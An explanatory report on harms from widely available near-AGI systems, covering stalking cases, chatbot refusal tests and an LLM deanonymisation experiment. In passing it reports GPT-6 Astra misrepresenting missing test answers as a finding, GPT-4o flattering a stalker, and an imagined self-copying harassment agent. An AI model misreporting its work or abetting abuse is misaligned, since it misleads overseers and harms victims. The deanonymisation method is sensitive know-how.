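# Expected harms from the gradual spread of near-AGI systems: harassment, attacks on minorities and election manipulation

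## What near-AGI, gradual spread and expected harm mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly all the mental work that people do. The best commercial systems of late 2026 come close to that description. Most users write code, look things up or handle email with them, but some use them to hurt people, for example to harass a former partner, spread hatred of a minority or manipulate an election. The expected yearly harm from such uses depends partly on how capable the systems are and partly on how many people have access to them, and one can change without the other.

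### Near-AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). People have meant different things by it ever since. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions and proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. An Emerging system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. The comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

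A system's level depends on how it performs on most cognitive tasks, so it can be brilliant at some and poor at others. Morris and colleagues did not define "most" with a number, but guessed that it would be a very high share, short of 100%. They think Competent AGI is the level that best fits what earlier writers meant by AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from intelligence testing instead. It defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its abilities. It scores ten abilities, from general knowledge to memory and speed, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. Those scores are now dated, but GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Because an average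 can hide gaps like this, Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a sample of adults on each of ten mental faculties separately. They expect a system that falls below the median on even one faculty to struggle with some real-world work.

A near-AGI system does most computer-based work about as well as a capable person, though unevenly, and is not superhuman across the board. It reaches roughly the Competent level on the DeepMind scale for much of that work and falls short on the rest. This definition is looser than that of Hendrycks and colleagues because someone with a harmful aim needs only the abilities that aim requires, not a balanced profile.

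The system also does not have to set its own goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. It is clearly enough for deliberate harm, since the person doing the harm supplies the goal. It matters in practice whether the system is a chatbot that returns text or an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a browser, email or a code editor so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person dictating each one.

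The best models are far better at mathematics than most people. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. The model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. It can also do clerical work, such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, searching the web and drafting an email with the results. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly forty minutes per task.

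The same models look worse when given a real job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and the graders would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the models it was testing to so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

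In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models tested met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's ranking of models. The gaps a user runs into also depend on the model. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

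*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as matching most human experts on most intellectual tasks that need only a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. When Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, told the model to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and built files on what cities owned, how old it was and what they had paid. When he asked for a fun version of a famously hard literature course, the first attempt was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify the lack of fun until he complained.

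Epoch AI's standard suits an employer but probably not a harasser. A report that meets 65% of the criteria fails because someone has to find and fix every fault in it. Someone who sends a hundred abusive messages loses little if a third of them have no effect. But a single mistake can expose a person who needs to stay hidden, so an assistant with poor judgement is a liability for them. The same model may therefore be near-AGI for one kind of harm and well short of it for another.

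### Deliberate harm

Deliberate harm is harm that a person or organisation intentionally causes with an AI system. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* similarly distinguishes misuse risks, which come from human decisions, from accident risks, such as a takeover by an AI system with the wrong goals. Martin is concerned with extinction and permanent tyranny, but the distinction also applies to smaller harms such as harassment campaigns.

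Morris and colleagues group accidental and incidental misuse with malicious misuse. That category needs narrowing, because only malicious misuse is deliberate harm. Harm is deliberate when the perpetrator intends what happens to the victim, whatever the perpetrator calls it. An official who orders the monitoring of a minority intends that monitoring, even if the official sincerely calls it public safety.

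This leaves out medical errors by unreliable software, racial bias in programs that recommend criminal sentences, mass unemployment, the slow loss of human control over decisions, and AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them. Sohl-Dickstein's *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* lists most of these alongside manipulation and surveillance, and some of them may well cause more harm than anything a malicious user does.

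AI agents make it harder to separate deliberate harm from a system's own misbehaviour, because an agent chooses its own steps. If its owner gives it a vague goal and it chooses a cruel way to reach it, the harm falls somewhere between the two. Only the owner's instructions would show which it is closer to, and those may be unavailable.

Morris and colleagues expected risks below their Expert level to come mostly from what people do, and the danger of a system deceiving its own operators to arise mainly at the Exceptional level and above. Models that are superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at judgement are hard to place in that ordering. It still seems about right for harassment or propaganda, since a person normally chooses the target.

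### Gradual spread

Gradual spread is the process by which an ability that only a few developers have at first becomes cheap and available to almost anyone. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple account of why it happens. Training a model takes computing power, and a developer spends some amount of money *i* on it. The hardware of the day turns that money into a number of operations, *h*(*i*), and the training methods of the day turn those operations into a level of performance *p*:

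*p* = *g*(*h*(*i*))

Training AI gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

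For a fixed level of performance *p*, the investment *i* needed to reach it falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For a fixed *i*, *p* rises, which they call the performance effect. The performance effect raises performance for every developer, but those with the most computing power start highest and so reach each new ability first. Pilz and colleagues describe how access to one ability spreads. At first only the largest investors can train a model that has it, then companies with moderate budgets can, and finally an individual can. By then, the largest investors have models that do considerably more.

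The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and improvements since then have hardly mattered. Some harms probably have similarly low ceilings. Once a model can write an effective threatening message, better prose would add almost nothing, so the harm depends mainly on how many people have access to such a model.

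In contests between attackers and defenders, a small lead can decide the outcome, for example when one side uses AI to run fake accounts and the other uses it to find them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their better models for defence, but acknowledge that some fields favour the attacker even then.

In its basic form, the model by Pilz and colleagues assumes that people can use only AI systems they train themselves. That assumption fits badly here, because hardly any stalkers train a language model. People use one through an app or download one, and Pilz and colleagues also discuss both routes. With an app, the developer keeps some control and can apply safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring or reports to the police. Models that people can download are called open-weight, which means the developer has published their trained parameters.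 Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them, and nobody can take them back.

A person whom the safeguards would stop has to wait for a good enough open-weight model, which may come out soon after the ability first appears. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, rate the best open-weight model of October 2026 as about equal in cybersecurity to the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. The lag in other fields could be longer or shorter.

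### Expected harm and uplift

Martin and Sohl-Dickstein both weigh a danger by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Martin's ratings are scores from 1 to 10 and rest, by Martin's own account, on intuition. For harms that happen many times a year one can do a little better, by splitting likelihood and severity into parts that somebody could in principle count:

*H* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *v* × *d*

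*H* is the expected harm per year. *N* is the number of people with access to the AI system, *a* the fraction of them who try to do a given kind of harm in a year, *s* the fraction of those people who succeed, *v* the average number of victims per success, and *d* the average harm per victim.

This example uses invented numbers to show how expected harm is calculated. Suppose ten million people have access to a chatbot, and each year one in ten thousand of them, or 1,000 people, try to use it to harass someone. If one in ten succeeds, with two victims each, there are 200 victims. If each victim loses five weeks of normal life, the expected harm is 1,000 weeks a year.

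The factors multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the total, and a safeguard that brought *s* close to zero would bring *H* close to zero however many people had the app. The access effect changes *N*, and the performance effect mainly changes *s*, *v* and *d*. Either effect could also change *a*, the share who try, because people attempt things that have become easy. Which effect adds more to *H* depends on the factors' starting values.

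The choice of unit for *d* is a judgement about values, because how many weeks of harassment equal one deceived voter can't be calculated. The formula also counts victims one at a time. Sohl-Dickstein also asks whether a harm would damage the institutions that people need to cope with the next one. If half the country no longer trusts an election, the harm is surely greater than the sum of what each deceived voter lost.

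*H* by itself does not tell us what the AI contributed, since people harassed each other before there were chatbots. Uplift is the harm a person can do with an AI system beyond what the same person could do without it:

uplift = *H* with the AI − *H* without the AI

Suppose that, without the chatbot, 600 of the same ten million people would have tried and one in twenty would have succeeded. That gives 30 successes, 60 victims and 300 weeks, so the uplift is 700 weeks, not 1,000. The uplift could even be negative, because someone who tells a chatbot their plan may do less harm than they would have without the chatbot if its developer alerts the police.

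It is hard to choose the right baseline for what people could do without the system. Morris and colleagues make a related point about self-driving cars, which they say are more informatively compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a stalker with a chatbot should be compared with a stalker who has a search engine, a phone and image-editing software. The baseline also changes over time. Once anyone can run a capable open-weight model at home, a new model's own uplift is only what it adds beyond that model, which may be little even if AI as a whole has added a lot.

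Public knowledge of these harms comes largely from single incidents, and a single incident is not enough to estimate any of the five factors. Suppose the police arrest somebody who used a chatbot to torment a neighbour. The arrest shows that at least one person tried and succeeded that year, but it would look the same whether nobody else tried or 999 others tried and gave up. The police can find out how many victims this person had and how badly they fared, but *v* and *d* are averages, and reporters have good reason to choose cases that are far from average. The selection can also work in the opposite direction, since a harasser who covers their tracks never makes the news. The incident doesn't reveal the uplift either, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done that year without a chatbot.

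An incident can show that something is possible, and chat logs, where they exist, can show which steps the person used the AI for. The numbers have to come from other sources: *N* from companies' user counts, *a* from account monitoring or surveys, *s* from experiments, and *v* and *d* from the victims. Knowing one of them is little help in estimating the others. For example, a researcher can measure *s* precisely in the laboratory without learning how many people would try.

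## Stalking and revenge with a chatbot's help

In *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (Foundation for American Innovation, April 2023), the policy analyst Samuel Hammond imagined what a rejected lover might do with an AI agent. A man gives a program his former girlfriend's name, photos, location, fears and food allergies, and tells it to terrorise her, avoid detection and copy itself. The program phones her with threats in synthetic voices, keeps sending her food she is allergic to, and submits dozens of credit card applications in her name. When she moves house, it finds her new location from a selfie. The man later regrets what he did but can't stop the program, because copies of it are running on thousands of computers. Eventually the woman downloads a program like it to take revenge.

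Hammond's point was that none of this requires superintelligence. The abilities, Hammond wrote, "mostly already exist".

### Which of the abilities exist

The program in the story can locate a person, impersonate people, order goods and credit, keep going for months, and copy itself.

| Ability | April 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | Skilled people could often place a photo from its background, slowly | AI does much of the same work quickly |
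| Impersonating | Software could clone a voice, and chatbots could imitate a writing style | The imitations are better and can hold a live conversation |
| Ordering | Experimental agents could use websites but soon lost their way | Agents fill in online forms and write emails as routine office work |
| Persisting | A simple script could repeat one action for months but could not adapt | Agents can change their approach, but somebody has to pay for them and providers can close their accounts |
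| Copying itself | Computer worms had done this for decades, without a language model inside | Small open-weight models run on home computers, while the best models need far larger machines |

Most of the abilities existed separately in 2023, but a stalker could not get a single program that combined them and worked without supervision. That has changed most for placing orders, because an agent that can update a company's customer records can also fill in a delivery form. Two obstacles remain that depend little on how capable the program is. Orders need a means of payment, which leaves a trail, and a bank checks an applicant's identity before it issues a card.

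Phillips (2026), in *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*, reported that a man used AI cloning software to pose as a well-known streamer and took about $260,000 from the creators of a cryptocurrency in a fake endorsement deal. A federal judge sent him to prison.

Copying is the least realistic part of the story, but it is also what makes the harm impossible to stop. If the copies relied on a commercial model, its developer could cut them all off. If each copy ran its own open-weight model, it would need a powerful computer, whose owner might well notice the load. A model small enough to go unnoticed would be worse at everything else in the story. This obstacle is shrinking as the models that fit on a home computer improve, but it has probably not gone away yet.

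### Whether a small minority is enough

Hammond also claimed that a small minority of people using AI like this would be enough to cause an "agentic tragedy of the commons". In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource, such as a pasture, for everybody by each taking a little too much. Here the shared resource would be something like people's ability to answer the phone without dread.

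A small minority of chatbot users can harm many people. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT had reached roughly 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, which is more than 500 million people. If one in 100,000 of them used it to stalk a former partner, there would be over 5,000 stalkers.

The minority may not be that small. Lyu and colleagues also cite European figures, drawn partly from a survey published in 2014, showing that 5% of women had experienced cyberstalking since the age of 15 and 11% had experienced cyber harassment. Those stalkers acted without chatbots, so AI could raise the expected harm even if nobody new took up stalking.

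Few cases involving a chatbot are known. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that the outlet had identified at least ten by February 2026 in which ChatGPT or a similar program fed a user's fixation on another person. This count includes only cases that reporters happened to find.

The other half of Hammond's claim, that everyone suffers, is much less well supported. Email spam degraded a shared resource because a spammer gains by writing to one more stranger, whoever it is. A stalker is after a particular person, so the harm falls on the target and the people around her. It would spread to the public only if the programs escaped their owners or if victims retaliated in large numbers, as in the story. There is no sign of either in the court cases below.

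### What the chatbots did in real cases

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster from near Pittsburgh, pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. He had harassed 11 women from five states, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). He turned up at their homes and workplaces, followed them, posted their pictures and private details online, and talked of breaking their jaws. When businesses banned him and people reported him to the police in one city, he moved to another. A judge sentenced him on 21 October to nearly four years in prison, WPXI reported in *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

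In *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office wrote that Dadig relied on a chatbot's advice, and connected that advice with his attempts to meet women at gyms. Court Watch, a news site that covers court filings, quotes the indictment at more length. Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". He said it urged him to continue the podcast because "haters" meant money, suggested he might meet his future wife at a gym, and told him to keep messaging women.

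In the passages that Court Watch quotes, ChatGPT encourages Dadig but does not pick a victim, find an address or write a threat. The evidence for the encouragement is also second-hand. As Ward points out in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, the claim that ChatGPT egged Dadig on came from Dadig himself. He is not an ideal source for what a chatbot said about him, because he broadcasts his own importance. TribLive reported that his lawyer told the court he had been severely mentally ill at the time, with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and three stays in hospital.

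Still, the claim is believable. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o, one of its models, was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. Pittsburgh gyms had been banning Dadig for harassing women since the summer of 2024, so he did not need a chatbot to start. But a friend who heard his podcast might have told him to stop. If ChatGPT replaced that friend, it helped him keep going for longer, an effect that is very hard to measure.

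The chatbot seems to have contributed less in Darren Zhou's case, and may even have reduced the harm. Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a girlfriend who had just left him. Over two months the messages turned into a plan to kill her and then himself. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the local sheriff's office, and detectives matched the chats with anonymous harassing messages she had saved. Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reports that Zhou pleaded guilty on 13 August to aggravated stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. He got eight years' probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor. The judge withheld adjudication, so Zhou has no felony conviction on his record.

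The public evidence suggests that Zhou used ChatGPT mainly as a diary. He did the harassing himself, by phone, text and social media. But the records that police received contained his messages without ChatGPT's replies, according to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today. Those records therefore don't show whether the chatbot tried to calm him down, played along or helped him plan.

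James Florence, a cyberstalker from Massachusetts, used chatbots to impersonate a victim. People made fake profiles of their victims long before chatbots existed, but they had to answer messages themselves. A chatbot can keep up many conversations in the victim's name at any hour, so it mostly helps stalkers by saving them labour and reaching more strangers.

The AI may have contributed most in a case that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. A woman who sued anonymously in April 2026 says that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive, dangerous and psychologically defective. He then sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). She also says that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. Her lawyers argue that without the model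 he could not have produced such long and authoritative-looking documents so fast. These are allegations, but the lawyers' claim is easy to believe, because few people can write a convincing psychological assessment.

Harassers can also use AI to generate images. In September 2026 a judge sentenced James Strahler to 15 years for crimes involving threats of violence and both real and AI-generated sexual images of many victims, according to Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). His targets included former partners, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026).

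Other stalkers of the same period did comparable damage with no reported help from AI. Prosecutors said that Percy Bryant phoned his victim about 600 times in one week, according to KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026). That is about 86 calls a day, so a stalker could make the calls in Hammond's story without AI. Vincent Storme of Chicago threatened and harassed six former partners, along with relatives, friends and employers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chicago Man Sentenced to Four Years in Federal Prison for Cyberstalking*. His four-year sentence was about the same as Dadig's.

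No public evidence in these cases shows a chatbot planning a campaign of harassment, and a better model might not have made every case worse. Dadig might have done less harm with a model that was better at disagreeing with him, which depends on the developer's training as well as the model's capability. GPT-4o, from 2024, was apparently good enough for the false reports, so for that kind of harm wider access matters more than further progress. Better agents would matter most in a case like Bryant's. An agent could make the calls, change its approach when the victim blocked a number, and perhaps take steps that nobody had asked for, so the stalker's own time would no longer limit the number of victims.

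### How chatbots answer abusers

These harms depend on how a chatbot responds to a user who is plainly an abuser. In December 2025, Lyu and colleagues tested six chatbots: ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Mistral Small and Qwen 3 Next. Each request was for a short message, in the abuser's voice, that justified some form of digital abuse.

The researchers tested five relationships between abuser and target, from spouse to stranger, and four kinds of abuse: sexual images, tracking, persistent sexual harassment, and threats. They combined these with four histories of consent and four degrees of resistance by the victim, up to blocking the abuser or seeking legal advice, which gave 320 situations. They worded each situation in five slightly different ways, so every chatbot received 1,600 requests, each in a fresh conversation. They counted an answer that warned the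 user but still wrote the message as a failure to refuse, because the abuser could use the text anyway.

Four of the six systems refused fewer than 1% of the requests. The other two, ChatGPT and Claude, refused most of them. Claude failed to refuse 3.4% of the time, or 0.7% excluding answers that came with a warning.

Lyu and colleagues then tested 300 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the target was a partner or a stranger. When the target was a partner, ChatGPT was 4.4 times as likely to comply and Claude 10.8 times. The researchers deliberately chose many situations in which the safeguards had already failed, so the results show that the relationship matters but not how often an ordinary user would get a chatbot to comply. The difference is still worrying, because most of the stalkers above targeted partners or former partners. Lyu and colleagues compare this greater compliance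 with the old legal practice of treating violence at home as a private matter.

When the researchers objected to a harmful answer, the chatbots acknowledged the problem within that conversation. In new conversations, 96% to 100% of the requests that had drawn harmful answers drew them again. This is to be expected of systems that don't learn from individual chats, but it means a victim or campaigner can't fix the problem by complaining to the chatbot.

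Lyu and colleagues argue that excuses are part of the abuse, because they make victims doubt their own experience and discourage them from seeking help, and that an abuser no longer has to think them up. But abusers have rarely needed help making excuses, so such a message may add little harm. The test did not cover practical help with finding or following somebody, where chatbots could be more useful to an abuser and safeguards could be stricter or weaker. It also used the interfaces meant for software developers, so the consumer apps may have behaved differently. The six models are now a year old, but companies' chatbots will probably continue to differ in what they refuse, and a user whom one chatbot refuses can open another for free.

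Real victims are more likely to ask a chatbot for protection than for help striking back, and the answers they get are poor too. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about abuse by a partner through phones, accounts and other devices from earlier research, Reddit and Quora. They put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% left out a critical safety warning. Several times, for example, GPT-4o recommended that people worried about spyware on their phones use a VPN, which hides internet traffic but does nothing about spyware.

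Some of the 114 survivors who gave their views on the answers found them overwhelmingly long, and some worried that the advice ignored the risk of provoking the abuser. Newer models would probably make fewer technical mistakes. But advising a victim is harder than writing an abuser's message, which only has to hurt, because the advice has to be correct and allow for what the abuser will do when he notices.

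### Reporting users to the police

When a stalker has already decided to act, refusing his requests does not protect the victim, but reporting him to the police might. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read the flagged ones in context, and the most serious are investigated further. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

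OpenAI now refers cases to law enforcement fairly often. In a post of 30 October 2026 it reported more than 200 referrals between July and September but gave no breakdown of them, as noted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell how many concerned stalkers, led to an arrest or were mistakes. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI offered no baseline for comparison. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

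OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months, and 28 emergency requests, up from 10. At 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI now volunteers information about violence more often than governments ask to read a user's conversations. That is still fewer than two referrals a year per million users.

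Zhou's case is the best argument for the practice. His former girlfriend had been afraid enough of him to end the relationship by phone, and his ChatGPT conversations contained details of his plan that she could not have known. A report to the police may also have stopped a crime in Brazil, where a man had discussed harming his eight-year-old son, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026).

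It is unclear whether Zhou would have killed anyone. He told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none, as 박 reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026). An officer who read the messages thought they went beyond venting and showed rehearsal and planning. The lawyer and the officer could both be right. Even if the plan was a fantasy, the stalking was real, and OpenAI's report very likely helped to end it.

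In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who, more than seven months later, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company did not tell the police about the account because it saw no "credible or imminent planning", Global News reported, and it has since made its threshold for telling them more flexible. OpenAI also told a Canadian minister that the killer had opened a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had failed to catch.

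The woman who sued over the false clinical reports makes a similar complaint. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut down her stalker's account in August 2025, and that a human reviewer called this a mistake and restored the account the next day. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. A judge then ordered the company to keep it blocked for the time being, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

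A lower threshold would catch more such people but also produce more false alarms, because real plans are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning violence, and that an automated filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 450 people with a plan and about 50,000 without one, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Human reviewers would then have to read the flagged conversations to find the real plans, and a novelist's murder plot or a furious rant about an ex can look much like one. If reviewers make that mistake, the police may visit someone who has done nothing.

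Reading users' conversations also does harm, and this harm does fall on everybody, much as Hammond feared, though it comes from the safeguard. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scans conversations and may pass them to the police. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* reports that, for privacy reasons, OpenAI did not at the time refer users who talked of harming only themselves.

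Few outside rules govern when an AI company should report a user. US law lets a company disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no standard for when it should, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Zhou case. Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks in 2026 and has published no threshold for doing so, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). The Huxiu article also raises a worry familiar from psychotherapy, where some courts have held that therapists must act when a patient threatens someone. If people know the listener may call the police, those who most need to talk may keep quiet, and then nobody gets a chance to calm them down or warn the victim.

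Reporting users to the police also does nothing about open-weight models that people run at home, and even an older model is good enough for false reports or fake profiles. A careful stalker can already avoid detection this way, and it will get easier. But Zhou was not careful, and Dadig discussed his chatbot on a podcast. People who confide in a chatbot tend to use whichever one is already on their phone, so reporting may still help police catch impulsive stalkers long after careful ones have switched to models they run at home.

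## An experiment in identifying anonymous people

Many people who fear a stalker, an employer or a government write online under a false name. Deanonymisation means finding out who is behind such an account. It has long been possible, but most accounts were safe because unmasking them took too much work.

Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that a zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out about 87% of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed data in tables, and forum posts are prose. To identify somebody from prose, a skilled investigator had to read the comments, note each hint about a job or a town, and check candidates one by one. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) say that the expertise and labour this required were a practical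 barrier that protected privacy.

### What the agent found

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify anonymous people as a human investigator would. They needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing direct identifiers such as the user's name, username and personal web addresses but keeping broader details such as universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user.

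The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and left almost all the others unanswered. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, where a person might have needed hours. Two measures describe such a result. Recall is the share of all targets correctly identified, and precision is the share of the identifications made that are correct:

recall = 226 / 338 ≈ 67%

precision = 226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

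An agent that gives a name only when it is nearly certain will have higher precision but lower recall.

Other groups were harder to identify. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the agent identified 13 and got 5 wrong. Among 36 Reddit users who had asked for comments on their CVs, it identified 9 and got 1 wrong. It probably identified so few because many of them wrote about software in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

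One test involved a real attempt to hide the targets' identities. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had removed some identifying details from interviews with 125 scientists before publishing them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who discussed their past research, and judged that it identified 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. Nobody has confirmed those names, so these figures are less certain than the others.

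### Searching 89,000 accounts

A stalker may instead know who the woman is and want to find her secret account. To test this task, Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. Their software extracted personal details from the posts, searched for similar accounts, compared the most likely candidates and rated its confidence in the best one. The researchers also adapted the method from the Netflix study as a baseline.

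| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI-based search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and comparison, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and comparison, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning effort is roughly how much computation a model spends before it answers. In this experiment, it made a clear difference only when errors had to be very rare.

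Recall fell slowly as the number of candidate accounts grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 accounts and 55% with 89,000. If the trend continued, it would be about 45% with a million, though nobody has tested that.

People who reveal more are much easier to identify. In another test, the researchers divided the film comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each and tried to match the halves using only opinions about films. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. At 90% precision, it was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% for people who had mentioned ten or more.

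### A thousand critics

Suppose a government used the agent to unmask 1,000 pseudonymous critics, and the agent did as well as it did on the 338 Hacker News users. It would correctly identify about 670, name the wrong person for about 74, and give no name for the rest. This would cost $1,000 to $4,000. If an investigator needed five hours per critic at $50 an hour (both figures are invented), the same job would cost $250,000.

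Each of the 74 innocent people would probably share a city, profession or religion with the critic they were mistaken for, because the agent looks for someone who fits the clues. A careful official could check each name before acting on it, but one who only wants to frighten people may not bother.

The calculation also assumes that every critic can be found, because every test user could be. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens otherwise. In slightly simpler notation:

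precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πF* + (1 − *π*)*G*)

Here *π* is the share of targets who can be found. The agent correctly identifies a share *T* of these targets and gives a wrong name for a share *F*. It also names someone for a share *G* of the targets who can't be found.

Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 critics can be found, and the agent wrongly names someone for one in ten of the other 800. It would identify 134 critics correctly but accuse 95 innocent people, 15 in place of critics who can be found and 80 in place of those who can't, so precision would drop from 90% to 59%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a user could lower it by accepting only confident answers. In a simulation with Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues could keep precision at 90% even when only one target in 10,000 had a match, but recall among targets with a match fell to about 9%.

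### How far the result carries over

People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not hiding. Even with the direct identifiers removed, their posts may reveal more than those of someone with a secret to keep, and they have professional profiles for an agent to find. Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured is probably higher than it would be for the average account. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better, which seems reasonable as long as the agent also gives up on people it can't find.

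Despite the bias in the sample, the experiment shows that a commercially available model can identify someone who has revealed enough, without human help and for a few dollars. It doesn't show how many people have revealed that much. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched for the people behind all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of them with ordinary workers, and could verify a match for only 43 (3.4%).

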